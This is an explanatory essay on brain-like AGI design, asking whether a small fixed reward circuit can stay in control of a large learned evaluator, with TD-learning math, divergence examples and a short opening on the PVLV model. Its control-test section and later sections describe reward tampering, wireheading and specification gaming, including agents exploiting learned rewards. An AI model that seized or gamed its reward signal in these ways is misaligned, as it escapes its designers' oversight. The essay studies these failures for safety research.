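# Whether a small hand-designed reward circuit can keep control of a much larger learned evaluator

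## The two-part design and what it means for the small part to stay in control

Some researchers expect engineers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of human thinking, roughly like a brain. It would have a small part and a much larger one. Programmers would write the small part by hand, as the genome lays down certain circuits in an animal, and it would stay fixed. It would sense a few things directly and signal how good or bad things are at the moment. The large part would start out empty and learn, within one lifetime, what the world is like, how to plan, and which plans tend to bring good signals. After enough learning, the large part would do nearly all of the thinking. It would act mostly on its own forecasts of the small part's signals, because the signals themselves come late and seldom. Whether the small part still controls the machine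 at that point matters because it is the main place where the programmers wrote down what they want.

### Reward, evaluation and temporal-difference learning

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score at any moment is called the *reward*. Neuroscientists use "primary rewards" or "innate drives" to mean much the same thing, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good.

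Suppose someone new to a town is hungry, turns down an unfamiliar lane, comes to a bakery counter and eats a bun. Sugar and fat on the tongue trigger a reward, say 10 points. Neither the lane nor the counter was rewarding in itself, but a creature that responded only to food already in its mouth would rarely eat. It needs a *learned evaluator*, a trained part that scores situations and plans by the reward likely to follow. Textbooks call this the value function or the critic. The *actor* proposes and carries out actions, and learns to favour those the critic scores well.

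The usual way to train a critic is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. The system does not wait to see how the whole morning turns out. It compares each score with the score a moment later, plus any reward received in between, and closes part of the gap:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

$V(s)$ is the score of the present situation, $V(s')$ is the score of the next one, and $r$ is the reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap closes each time, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, all scores start at zero and, for simplicity, $\gamma = 1$. On the first visit the counter's score rises to 5, halfway to the bun's 10, while the lane stays at 0 because the counter's score was still 0 when the newcomer reached it. On the second visit the lane rises to 2.5 and the counter to 7.5. On the third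 they reach 5 and 8.75. After a few weeks both are close to 10, and the newcomer gladly turns into the lane even with no bun in sight.

The lane's score was learned from the counter's score, which is itself a prediction, and not directly from eating buns. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, which means using a system's own later predictions as training targets for its earlier ones. Bootstrapping makes learning fast, but the reward enters the chain at only one point, when the newcomer eats a bun. If the baker stops putting sugar in the buns, the counter's score drops on the next visit and the lane's score drops on the visit after that, provided that the newcomer keeps eating the buns.

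### A brain sorted by what learns from scratch

The fullest account of the two-part machine starts from neuroscience. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its early outputs are useless to the animal (random twitches, perhaps) and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, puts more than 90% of the human brain's volume in this category, which he calls the *learning subsystem*. It consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some smaller pieces. The rest is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he calls it the *steering subsystem*.

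Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the blank slate. In Byrnes's account, the genome still specifies the learning rules, the wiring plan between regions, and settings such as the learning rate. It doesn't specify the billions or trillions of adjustable values that are learned from experience.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in a tax program that attach a certain form if the client lives in Texas. It has a great many specific rules. One raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, reducing fertility and growth, and dulling pain. Some rules drive behaviour without any learning, which makes sense where an animal must get something right from birth or where one mistake would kill it. Others send teaching signals that steer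 the learning subsystem, which is how the steering subsystem got its name. Byrnes gives the example of a squirrel and a human, whose learning machinery is roughly similar, but whose different rewards lead the squirrel to bury nuts and the human to gain social status. He admits that this is oversimplified.

Byrnes compares species as evidence that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, a part of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The pattern is suggestive, as he says, but it rests on a few species and a crude measure. It also bears on the question of control, though Byrnes doesn't discuss that here. If a large difference in size were enough to make the small part lose control of the large one,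 the loss should be more evident in people than in frogs.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reach the same division from a different kind of data. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort cells by which genes are active. The regions with the most neurons, such as the cortex and cerebellum, mostly repeat the same cell types, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko argue that learning machinery grows by copying a module, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own hardware. Swallowing alone requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in sequence while adjusting for breathing. They thank Byrnes for the subsystem concept, so although the atlases are independent of his work, their interpretation of the data is not.

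Their finding also qualifies the word "small". The brain's steering subsystem is small in volume but intricate, with hundreds of specialised circuits that evolution has tuned. A reward function that a programmer writes in an afternoon would be simple as well as small, so evidence that the steering subsystem keeps control does not automatically apply to it.

Others proposed versions of the two-part view before Byrnes. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience and AI researcher, describes an "old brain" that holds the drives and a "new brain" that models the world. Unlike Byrnes, he concludes that AGI built on this understanding carries little risk of catastrophe. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific training signals into the brain, adopts Byrnes's version in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes distinguishes his view from the "triune brain" model of the 1960s and 70s,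 which stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of both subsystems, and even fruit flies seem to have a counterpart of each.

Researchers disagree about the learning-from-scratch claim. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of his 2026 revisions, Byrnes lists Hawkins, Dileep George and Randall O'Reilly, whose PVLV model of the dopamine system also separates innate from learned responses, as likely allies. He lists as opponents most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who think that evolution put ready-made abilities into the cortex. If the opponents are right about brains, an engineer could still build the two-part design, but the human case would be a weaker guide to how it would behave, because some of what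 keeps people's values in line might come from innate content in the large part.

### Why the small part needs its own senses

A fixed circuit has trouble referring to anything that the large part has learned. People have feelings about debt, grades, popularity and soy sauce, but none of these concepts exists in the brain at birth. Each forms as a pattern of connections in the cortex, and its location differs from person to person. The genome therefore cannot wire "the debt neurons" to a circuit for bad feelings. Programmers would face the same problem. Byrnes says in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* that a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease is a concept buried inside a large, hard-to-interpret data structure, and that writing motivation code that refers to it is not straightforward.

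A programmer might want the reward circuit to penalise lying, but the circuit has no access to the concept of a lie. In practice, the penalty arrives when somebody notices a lie, so a penalty for lying can produce exactly the same training record as a penalty for getting caught.

A fixed circuit can respond to cues simple enough to specify in advance, but it needs its own senses to detect them. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse, for which an expanding dark blob in the upper visual field often means a diving bird. The mouse has an innate detector for such blobs, connected directly to a circuit for running away. This detector cannot be in the visual cortex, because the cortex may not learn to represent expanding blobs, and even if it does, the genome doesn't determine which neurons will do so. Mammals therefore process vision both in the visual cortex, for the learning subsystem, and in the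 superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, for the steering subsystem. Taste and smell also have double pathways. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy engineering. Byrnes replies that he would deliberately give an AGI two sensory systems, one for cues that matter in every lifetime and one for patterns too specific for any genome to list, such as the smell of an individual tree.

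Innate sensors alone still couldn't detect debt or honesty. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem responds to such concepts through a set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each belongs to the learning subsystem and learns to forecast one particular signal of the steering subsystem, such as tears, goosebumps, a sweet taste, or the overall goodness of what is happening. In Marblestone's description, a predictor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learned world model. The inputs that help it forecast its signal keep their influence, and the others fade. After enough experience, the thought of an unpaid bill, or of a blunder in front of an admired colleague, activates the predictors for distress, which send the steering subsystem a signal that its fixed rules can use. The steering subsystem can also override a predictor when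 its own sensory input justifies doing so.

This arrangement raises a worry about control because, on anything more abstract than pain, food or a looming shape, the steering subsystem depends on predictors that are part of the system it is supposed to steer. It can check those predictors only against its own crude sensors.

Marblestone himself says the theory's details are far from validated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey he co-wrote, lists working out the brain's loss and reward functions as one of eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, and describes many of the proposals it covers as embryonic.

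### What designers might put in the small part

A brain-like AGI would have what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot", a place in the source code where the programmers can put whatever they like. He sorts the candidates for this slot into three classes.

| Class of innate drive | Examples | In people? | In a future AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed to reach general intelligence at all | Curiosity; attention to human speech and activity | Yes | Yes |
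| B: the rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness; hunger, pain, disgust | Usually | Only if someone works out how they function and developers add them |
| C: anything else | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell; doing what a supervisor wants | No | Yes, by default |

Class A matters most early in training. A system that knows nothing has no reason to explore, so something has to push it, and without direction its curiosity might lead it to look for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes thinks the push becomes unnecessary later, because a capable system will have learned that seeking information is useful. He is unsure what else belongs in Class A.

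Byrnes argues for keeping social instincts out of class A by pointing to high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some of them. They understand language, science and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and can say correctly what is or isn't honourable, but they aren't motivated by honour. They seem to show that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives, though Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, so they are weaker evidence about a mind with none.

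He expects developers to choose Class C, since a reward for a rising bank balance is easy to write and would work well for a while. He argues that it would stop working once the system became competent enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. The class also contains drives that would be excellent to have. Nobody knows how to implement the last example in the table, doing whatever the supervisor wants, because a supervisor's wishes are a learned concept and a fixed circuit cannot detect them.

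### A proposed design, and how it differs from a language model

Nobody has built a machine with this design. The idea combines a forecast about where AI research will end up with a hypothesis about how brains work. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though it could take less time or more.

Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text that people wrote. Byrnes holds that their abilities come overwhelmingly from this imitation, with reward playing a secondary part, whereas in the brain-like design every preference has to grow out of the reward. As Chen and Macosko describe the usual practice, developers then adjust the trained language model using rewards from a second model, fitted to people's judgments of which answers they prefer. That second model is also learned and has nothing like a hand-written detector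 for blobs or sugar. Marblestone points out that a language model's stored knowledge stays fixed once training ends. A brain-like system would keep learning in use, so its evaluations could shift years after anyone last inspected them.

The contrast is less sharp than it was, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. Training a very large network with a short grading script resembles the two-part design. Still, good behaviour in a chatbot is weak evidence about a machine whose motives all come from reward. Conversely, Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain would be of little use for AI safety.

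### Three tests of control

Byrnes maintains that all human motivations, including noble ones, come ultimately from the steering subsystem. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always zero, and would never develop a motive such as a concern for justice. Even if he is right, the steering subsystem could be the source of every motive without being in control, because a motive can begin in a reward and then persist without it, or be satisfied in ways the reward's designer would hate. Tracing every motive to the steering subsystem also makes some cases hard to classify. A hunger striker seems to defy the subsystem, but on Byrnes's view one innate drive is outweighing another, and the subsystem has not lost control. Control therefore needs a definition that allows observations to count as evidence against it. Three tests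 supply one, and they largely follow distinctions that Byrnes draws in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*.

**The evaluator keeps tracking the reward.** The score that the learned evaluator gives a plan should match the reward the plan would bring. Byrnes calls this inner alignment. The failure is called *predictor drift*, as when the newcomer still values the lane long after the bakery has closed. A match is hardest to achieve for plans that nobody has tried, because an evaluator can agree with every past reward and still score a new plan very inaccurately.

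**The agent behaves as the designer intended.** An agent can fail this test even if the evaluator is perfectly accurate, because the circuit may reward the wrong thing. Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment. For example, if the circuit rewards sweetness as a proxy for nourishment, an agent can earn plenty of reward by living on sweet buns without being well nourished. This is *specification gaming*. An agent that understands the reward but disregards it also fails the test.

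**The agent does not take over what the reward circuit senses.** The newcomer might find a drug that produces the feeling of a good meal without any food. *Reward tampering* is any such interference with the circuit, its sensors or what reaches them. Everitt and Hutter (2018) listed sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning, including badly specified rewards, wireheading (an agent seizes its reward signal) and delusion boxes (an agent feeds itself false observations).

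The small part's size alone does not decide any of these tests. The chess program AlphaZero learned superhuman strategy from about as small a steering subsystem as anyone could write, a reward function that detects checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. It does well on the second and third tests because checkmate is exactly what the designers wanted and no legal move can affect the code that detects it. These safeguards have little to do with the circuit, and an agent acting in the real world has neither.

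The tests can also conflict. An evaluator that forecast reward with complete accuracy would give a very high score to a plan for breaking into the reward circuit and setting it to maximum, because the plan would produce that reward. Passing the first test perfectly would therefore make the evaluator more likely to fail the third, while an evaluator that scored the break-in low would be mispredicting its reward. Byrnes prefers the misprediction. Although an update that makes the break-in look attractive improves the forecast, he would still want the designers to find a way to block it.

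## Mathematical analysis of when learned predictors drift from the reward they predict

A learned evaluator trains mostly on its own later scores. Its scores might converge on the reward they are supposed to predict, converge on something else, or grow without limit, depending on how corrections from the reward mix with the rest of its training.

### Byrnes's override circuit

Byrnes describes where the corrections come from in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*. He starts with a *short-term predictor*, a trained unit that receives many inputs about what the animal senses, is doing and plans to do. He calls these inputs the context. The unit learns to output what its teaching signal will be a moment later, say 0.3 seconds. On its own it could make a flinch start slightly earlier, but it couldn't prepare the body for a meal ten minutes away.

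To get a longer forecast, Byrnes feeds the output back to the unit as its own teaching signal, through a switch in the steering subsystem. His example is digestive enzymes, which an animal should start making before the food arrives. The switch sets both the amount of enzyme the body makes and the teaching signal that the predictor receives. It has three rules:

1. By default it *defers*. The body makes as much enzyme as the predictor's output calls for, and the same number goes back to the predictor as its teaching signal.
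2. If the animal is eating and lacks enzymes, the switch overrides the predictor with a signal to make them.
3. If production has run for a long time and no food has come, the switch overrides the predictor with a signal to stop.

Suppose a worm digs in the seabed for several minutes and nothing in its context changes. The predictor's output is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. While the switch defers, the teaching signal is also 3, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. The error would also be zero if the output were 7, so deferring can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one, however long it lasts. Only the rare overrides can correct the predictor. When the worm reaches food and an override sends a 10, the predictor adjusts upwards. Because the context was the same throughout the dig, this also raises the predictor's output four minutes before the food on the next dig. Over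 many digs, the upward and downward corrections come to balance.

When the context does change, the predictor can learn without an override. Its new output becomes the target for its output 0.3 seconds earlier, which is a form of TD learning. Byrnes concludes that this trains the predictor to forecast the next override, however far off it is. If each attempt moved the lesson back only 0.3 seconds, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million holidays. Byrnes answers that some of the context stays the same. Someone who goes upstairs to fetch a sweater has the idea of the sweater in mind the whole way, so the pleasure of putting it on can attach to that idea in one step.

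Byrnes worked through this circuit in his head and hasn't simulated it. One reader of the post pointed out that the forecast affects the event it forecasts, since making more enzyme now makes a "stop" override more likely later. Byrnes replied with made-up numbers. At an output of 2, the override value might be 0 on 90% of occasions and 10 on the rest, which averages 1, so training lowers the output. At 1.7, it might be 0 on 83% of occasions and 10 on 17%, which averages 1.7, so the output stays there.

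He also noted that the scheme fails if the override always equals the predictor's current output. Every output then counts as correct, and the predictor keeps its random initial value. Phobias may confirm themselves in a similar way, and the PVLV model of the dopamine system has a safeguard against such self-training. An override can correct a predictor only if the steering subsystem has some evidence that didn't come from the predictor.

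### Switch and summation

Byrnes's circuit combines reward and forecast differently from textbook reinforcement learning. In his *switch* version, the training target is one or the other:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} R & \text{during an override}\\ V(s') & \text{while deferring}\end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning papers use the *summation* version, in which the target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted forecast. A predictor trained with the switch forecasts the next override, while one trained by summation forecasts the discounted total of all future rewards. If the newcomer's lane leads to a bun worth 10 and then a coffee worth 4, the lane scores 10 under the switch and about 14 under summation.

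The two versions agree for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because each game has a single reward at the end. Byrnes thinks brains are closer to the switch. To him, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. He holds this view tentatively, since either version can reproduce the other if the reward is allowed to depend on the value, and he doubts that the choice matters much overall.

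The choice between the switch and summation affects drift. Under the switch, an override removes the forecast from the target, so the predictor's errors can't affect the correction. Under summation, $V(s')$ stays in the target even at the moment of reward, but summation with a discount makes unsupported scores fade. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, each update removes 0.1% of the score if the situation is unchanging and there is no reward. With an update every 0.3 seconds, the score halves in about three and a half minutes. Byrnes leaves discounting out of his discussion, and without it an unsupported score under the switch stays the same until an override arrives.

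### The dispute over stability

Another reader objected that zero error doesn't imply a steady output. While the switch defers, the error is zero whenever the output now equals the output 0.3 seconds later. A constant output meets that condition, but so does a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds. The learning rate makes no difference in either case, because the error is zero.

Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero but doubted that the predictor would ever get into such a state. Its output depends only on the context and its adjustable parameters, so the same context gives the same output unless the parameters change, and he expects them to change over seconds. The reader answered that a neuron can fire rhythmically in response to a constant input, and that a unit with an internal delay can oscillate when it receives its own output.

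The reader then constructed a case in which an oscillating output has less error than any steady one. Overrides arrive every 0.45 seconds and last 0.15 seconds, and they alternately force the signal to 1 and to 0. The best steady output is 0.5, which is wrong during every override. An output that flips between 1 and 0 every 0.15 seconds matches every override and is consistent with itself in between. Byrnes replied that the predictor is one component of a larger system, and that zero error in one component doesn't make the design good. He added that people don't get goosebumps that come and go several times a second, and that a bodily reaction such as a startle has to finish once it starts. The reader wondered whether epileptic seizures might be this kind of instability. Byrnes thought not, because seizures seem to have many causes and can begin in regions that don't make these predictions.

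Byrnes's reply seems adequate for an engineered system, since a designer can choose a predictor with no internal rhythm. When applied to brains, the reply relies on introspection and a guess about time scales, and neither side offered a proof.

The reader also worried that overrides are too rare to teach the predictor much. The reader estimated that if the steering subsystem overrides for one second a week, the predictor is learning about 0.002% of the time. The correct figure is about 0.00017%, since a week has 604,800 seconds. The slow learning that Byrnes relies on to prevent oscillation makes this worse, because each correction changes the predictor less.

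Byrnes answered that an override usually lasts longer than a moment. Someone who finally calms down at the top of a ladder probably stands there for another 5 or 10 seconds before climbing down. He added that the hippocampus can replay the episode, perhaps ten times over the next day. A ten-second episode and ten replays add up to 110 seconds, or 0.018% of the week. He also argued that a thousandth of the learning rate with a thousand times the repetitions would produce the same trained predictor. The reader objected that life doesn't supply that many repetitions, and estimated that a quiet lifetime contains fewer than 10,000 flinches.

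The share of time spent deferring to the predictor is a poor measure of whether it will drift. The predictor learns nothing from deferral while the situation stays the same, so hours of it don't dilute the corrections. Drift can only happen when the context changes and the predictor learns from its own next output, which is the case that temporal-difference (TD) theory covers.

### When TD learning converges

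TD learning is well behaved when the world is small enough for a system to store a separate score for every situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the standard argument that each full round of exact bootstrapping multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, a hundred rounds cut the largest error to at most 37% of its original size. Without discounting, the argument does not guarantee that the error shrinks.

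A brain or a large network can't store a score for every situation. It has to compute scores from features that many situations share, which researchers call *function approximation*. The simplest kind is linear:

$$V_w(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi_k(s)$ is how strongly feature $k$ is present in situation $s$, such as the smell of bread in the lane, and $w_k$ is the weight that the system has learned for that feature. The TD update now adjusts the weights:

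$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)\,]\,\phi_k(s)$$

The bracket contains the same gap between successive scores as before. But changing the weight for the smell of bread changes the score of every place that smells of bread, perhaps including the place that served as the target.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that this procedure converges if the features are linear, the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, and the experience is *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from the behaviour whose results the system is trying to predict. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025) set out these conditions in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*. On-policy experience helps because the agent next enters the situation whose score it has just used as a target, and then updates that score too.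 It therefore never keeps using a score as a target without also correcting it.

Earlier proofs of how fast TD learning converges mostly assumed that something artificially keeps the weights within bounds. Lee and Orabona (2025) removed this assumption. Their bound on the expected error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates, so a hundred times as many updates makes the bound about ten times smaller. In plain on-policy TD learning with linear features, the weights stay within bounds without an artificial constraint, even when rewards are rare.

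The guarantee applies only when behaviour is fixed, but an agent that acts on its evaluations changes its behaviour as they change. The weights also converge to scores that are as consistent with one another as the features allow, which may not be the true scores. For example, if a bakery and a candle shop have the same features, they get the same score until the features change.

### When it can diverge

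*Off-policy* learning uses experience from a behaviour other than the one the system is evaluating, such as old memories or another agent's records. Combined with bootstrapping and function approximation, it can make the scores grow without limit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, call this combination the *deadly triad*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), from the AI company DeepMind, explains that updating one situation's score can also change the score of the situation it bootstraps from, and an off-policy learner may not visit that other situation often enough to correct the error. The researchers then measured how often deep networks diverge in practice.

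*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts the classic example, which Leemon Baird constructed in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, but the learner samples all six equally often. The inner state is therefore used as a target far more often than it is updated, and the weights grow without limit. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that also used bootstrapping and function approximation, but learned from its own games and succeeded.

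The survey's claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is too strong for large networks, because the convergence proof needs linear features and a deep network isn't linear. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, cites an example in which even on-policy learning diverges. Errors can also spread even when learning doesn't diverge. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), on-policy networks learned to evaluate positions in simple two-dimensional navigation tasks, and values leaked between places that looked close together but were separated by a sharp boundary. Better representations of the space reduced the leak.

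*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the problem to bootstrapping, which typically doesn't minimise any fixed quantity. Unlike an ordinary learning algorithm, which moves towards a fixed target, a bootstrapped one changes its own target as it learns.

How far can the experience depart from on-policy before the guarantee fails? Overmars and colleagues answer this for linear features and a class of processes in which every step can also go the other way. They compare the odds of going forwards rather than backwards between two states in the process that the system evaluates with the odds in the one that supplies its experience. If these differ by a factor of at most $c$, learning converges whenever

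$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}$$

The odds may differ by up to 22% at a discount of 0.9, but by only 2% at 0.99. This is a problem for anyone who wants a far-sighted agent, because the guarantee tolerates smaller differences as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. Learning may still converge outside the limit, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Overmars and colleagues describe several modified algorithms that do converge off-policy, each with a drawback. Baird's own remedy is slow and needs two independent samples of what happens next. Later methods need a second set of parameters, or reweight the updates in a way that can make them very noisy.

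### Two states and one weight

A small constructed example shows how bootstrapping can override a correct reward. Suppose the bakery has closed for good, so the true value of both the lane and the counter is 0. The newcomer's evaluator has a single feature, roughly "bakery-ness", which is twice as strong at the counter as in the lane. With one weight $w$, the lane's score is $w$ and the counter's is $2w$. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0.99.

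Start with $w = 1$. When the newcomer walks from the lane to the counter, the lane's target is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. The gap is 0.98, and a tenth of it goes into the weight:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \cdot 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

The lane's score has moved towards its target, but the counter uses the same weight, so the counter's score has risen from 2 to 2.196 and the gap has grown.

When the newcomer stands at the counter and finds no bun, the target is 0 and the evaluator plays no part in it:

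$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 - 2w)\cdot 2 = 0.6\,w$$

This grounded update is much stronger than a bootstrapped one, but several bootstrapped updates can outweigh it.

| Bootstrapped updates per grounded update | Change in $w$ per round | $w$ after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.659 | effectively 0 |
| 5 | × 0.958 | about 0.013 |
| 6 | × 1.051 | about 150 |

The evaluator still learns that the bakery is worthless when there are five bootstrapped updates to each grounded one, but with six, the value it assigns to the lane grows without limit, even though every grounded signal it receives is correct. Kang describes a similar two-state case, also with no reward and a discount of 0.99, in which off-policy TD learning moves away from the right answer.

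Slower learning doesn't prevent the drift. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, five bootstrapped updates per grounded one make $w$ grow by about 0.8% per round. Byrnes's slow parameter changes may prevent rapid oscillation, but they don't prevent this kind of drift. Removing any one ingredient of the triad does. With a separate weight for each place, the counter's score falls to 0 and the lane's follows, whatever the ratio of bootstrapped to grounded updates. A discount factor below 0.5 would also work, because the bootstrapped update would then shrink $w$, but a reward ten steps away would count for less than a thousandth of its value.

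The rarity of an override that lasts one second in 604,800 is not enough to make a brain-like system diverge, as a change to the example here shows. Suppose the newcomer stays in the lane for five steps before walking on to the counter. That makes six updates in the lane to one at the counter, the ratio that diverged before. But in five of the six, the newcomer is still in the lane at the next step, so the update compares the lane's score with itself and multiplies $w$ by 0.999. The whole round multiplies $w$ by about 0.66, so over repeated rounds the weight goes to zero. Divergence requires training to over-represent the step from lane to counter relative to what the newcomer finds on arrival.

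Replay is one possible way this could happen in a brain, or in an AGI built like one. Byrnes appeals to replayed memories to make up for rare overrides. Replaying the moment of finding no bun would help, but replaying only the pleasant approach would hurt. A refinement he later added to the circuit could also cause the problem. Under it, the brain skips an update when something unrelated interrupts a train of thought, such as a phone alarm during a maths problem, which is sensible because the alarm is no evidence about the maths. But if interruptions regularly came after the newcomer had imagined the counter and before imagining what was on it, the brain would update on the approach but not on the outcome.

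Nobody has shown that either possibility occurs at a damaging rate. The threshold, which is between five and six in this example, would be different with other features. A large network has many weights and may learn to tell the lane from the counter, which would remove the link that causes the problem. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so a runaway evaluation in a brain would presumably get stuck at an extreme instead of growing forever. Even so, an accurate reward circuit isn't enough to keep the evaluator accurate. A designer would also have to control which experiences the evaluator learns from and in what proportions.

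### Mistaking value for reward

In the bakery example the reward was right and only the forecast went wrong. A different error arises when a system treats the forecast as if it were the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens then. Reward should mark what is good in itself, whereas value also marks what leads to it, as the lane leads to the bun. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy reward $\hat r$ as conflating the two if

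$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best possible behaviour. The constants $c$ (which must be positive) and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, runs from just above 0 up to 1, where value has replaced reward entirely.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can try to reach an instrumental state, which has reward $-1$ but leads to a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state and has to wait a long time for another chance. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

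If $M = 100$ and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, an agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 102 steps and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is 97% true reward and 3% value. The instrumental state is worth nearly as much as the goal because the goal comes next, so even 3% of its value outweighs its reward of −1. With value measured relative to the common state, staying in the instrumental state gives a proxy reward of about 1.9 per step, while going round the cycle averages about 1.0. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stops one step short of the goal and stays there, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect once $M$ is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

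They trace the result to two properties of the environment. The highly rewarding states are hard to revisit, and at least one state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. They expect the problem to arise in many complex environments with both properties, but their theorem covers only the three-state case. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

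Value can enter a reward function through people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about what the behaviour will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from comparisons of single steps, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant. They point to an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting proxy reward.

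In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work with Marklund. The algorithm scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. It learns the reward and value functions separately, so that people's expectations about the future go into the value function instead of the reward function. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and a slight mixture of the two is enough to cause the failure.

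A hand-designed circuit avoids the problem with people's choices, but its designer can make the same mistake directly. Programmers often reward progress because it speeds up learning. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around it. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often explain innate desires for food and play as rewards for things that only indirectly serve genetic fitness.

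They don't discuss Byrnes's circuit, but when that circuit defers to the evaluator, it sends the evaluator's score down the channel that otherwise carries reward. Byrnes does this on purpose, because he uses "reward" to mean what the evaluator's score should be now, including the animal's future prospects. In the switch version, nothing adds these signals up over time. The danger arises if an engineer connects the same signal to a standard algorithm that does add them up. In an unchanging situation, the target would then be $V + \gamma V$, the deferred score counted as reward plus the discounted forecast. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, each update would multiply the score by 1.099, so the score would more than double in eight updates with no outside reward.

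Even in the switch version, a high deferred score is a reason to carry on. It keeps Byrnes walking up the stairs towards his sweater, and it could also keep an agent on the top rung of a ladder until an override intervened. The enzyme circuit stops production when no food comes. A similar rule for motivation would need to detect that the agent was making no progress, and a timer that responded to an unchanging scene wouldn't always be enough. In *Private Eye*, another game with a learned reward, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but it mostly ran left and right underneath. The scene kept changing, so such a timer wouldn't have gone off. To recognise the lack of progress, the steering subsystem would have needed the learned concept of catching a suspect, which it lacks.

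## Simulations of the brain's dopamine system in the PVLV model

One way to keep a learned evaluator from drifting is to avoid training it on its own forecasts. Computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and his collaborators built a model of the brain's dopamine system that does this, called PVLV (primary value, learned value, pronounced "Pavlov"). The design makes the evaluator somewhat less able to look ahead, and a gap in it can let a learned value persist after its reward stops.

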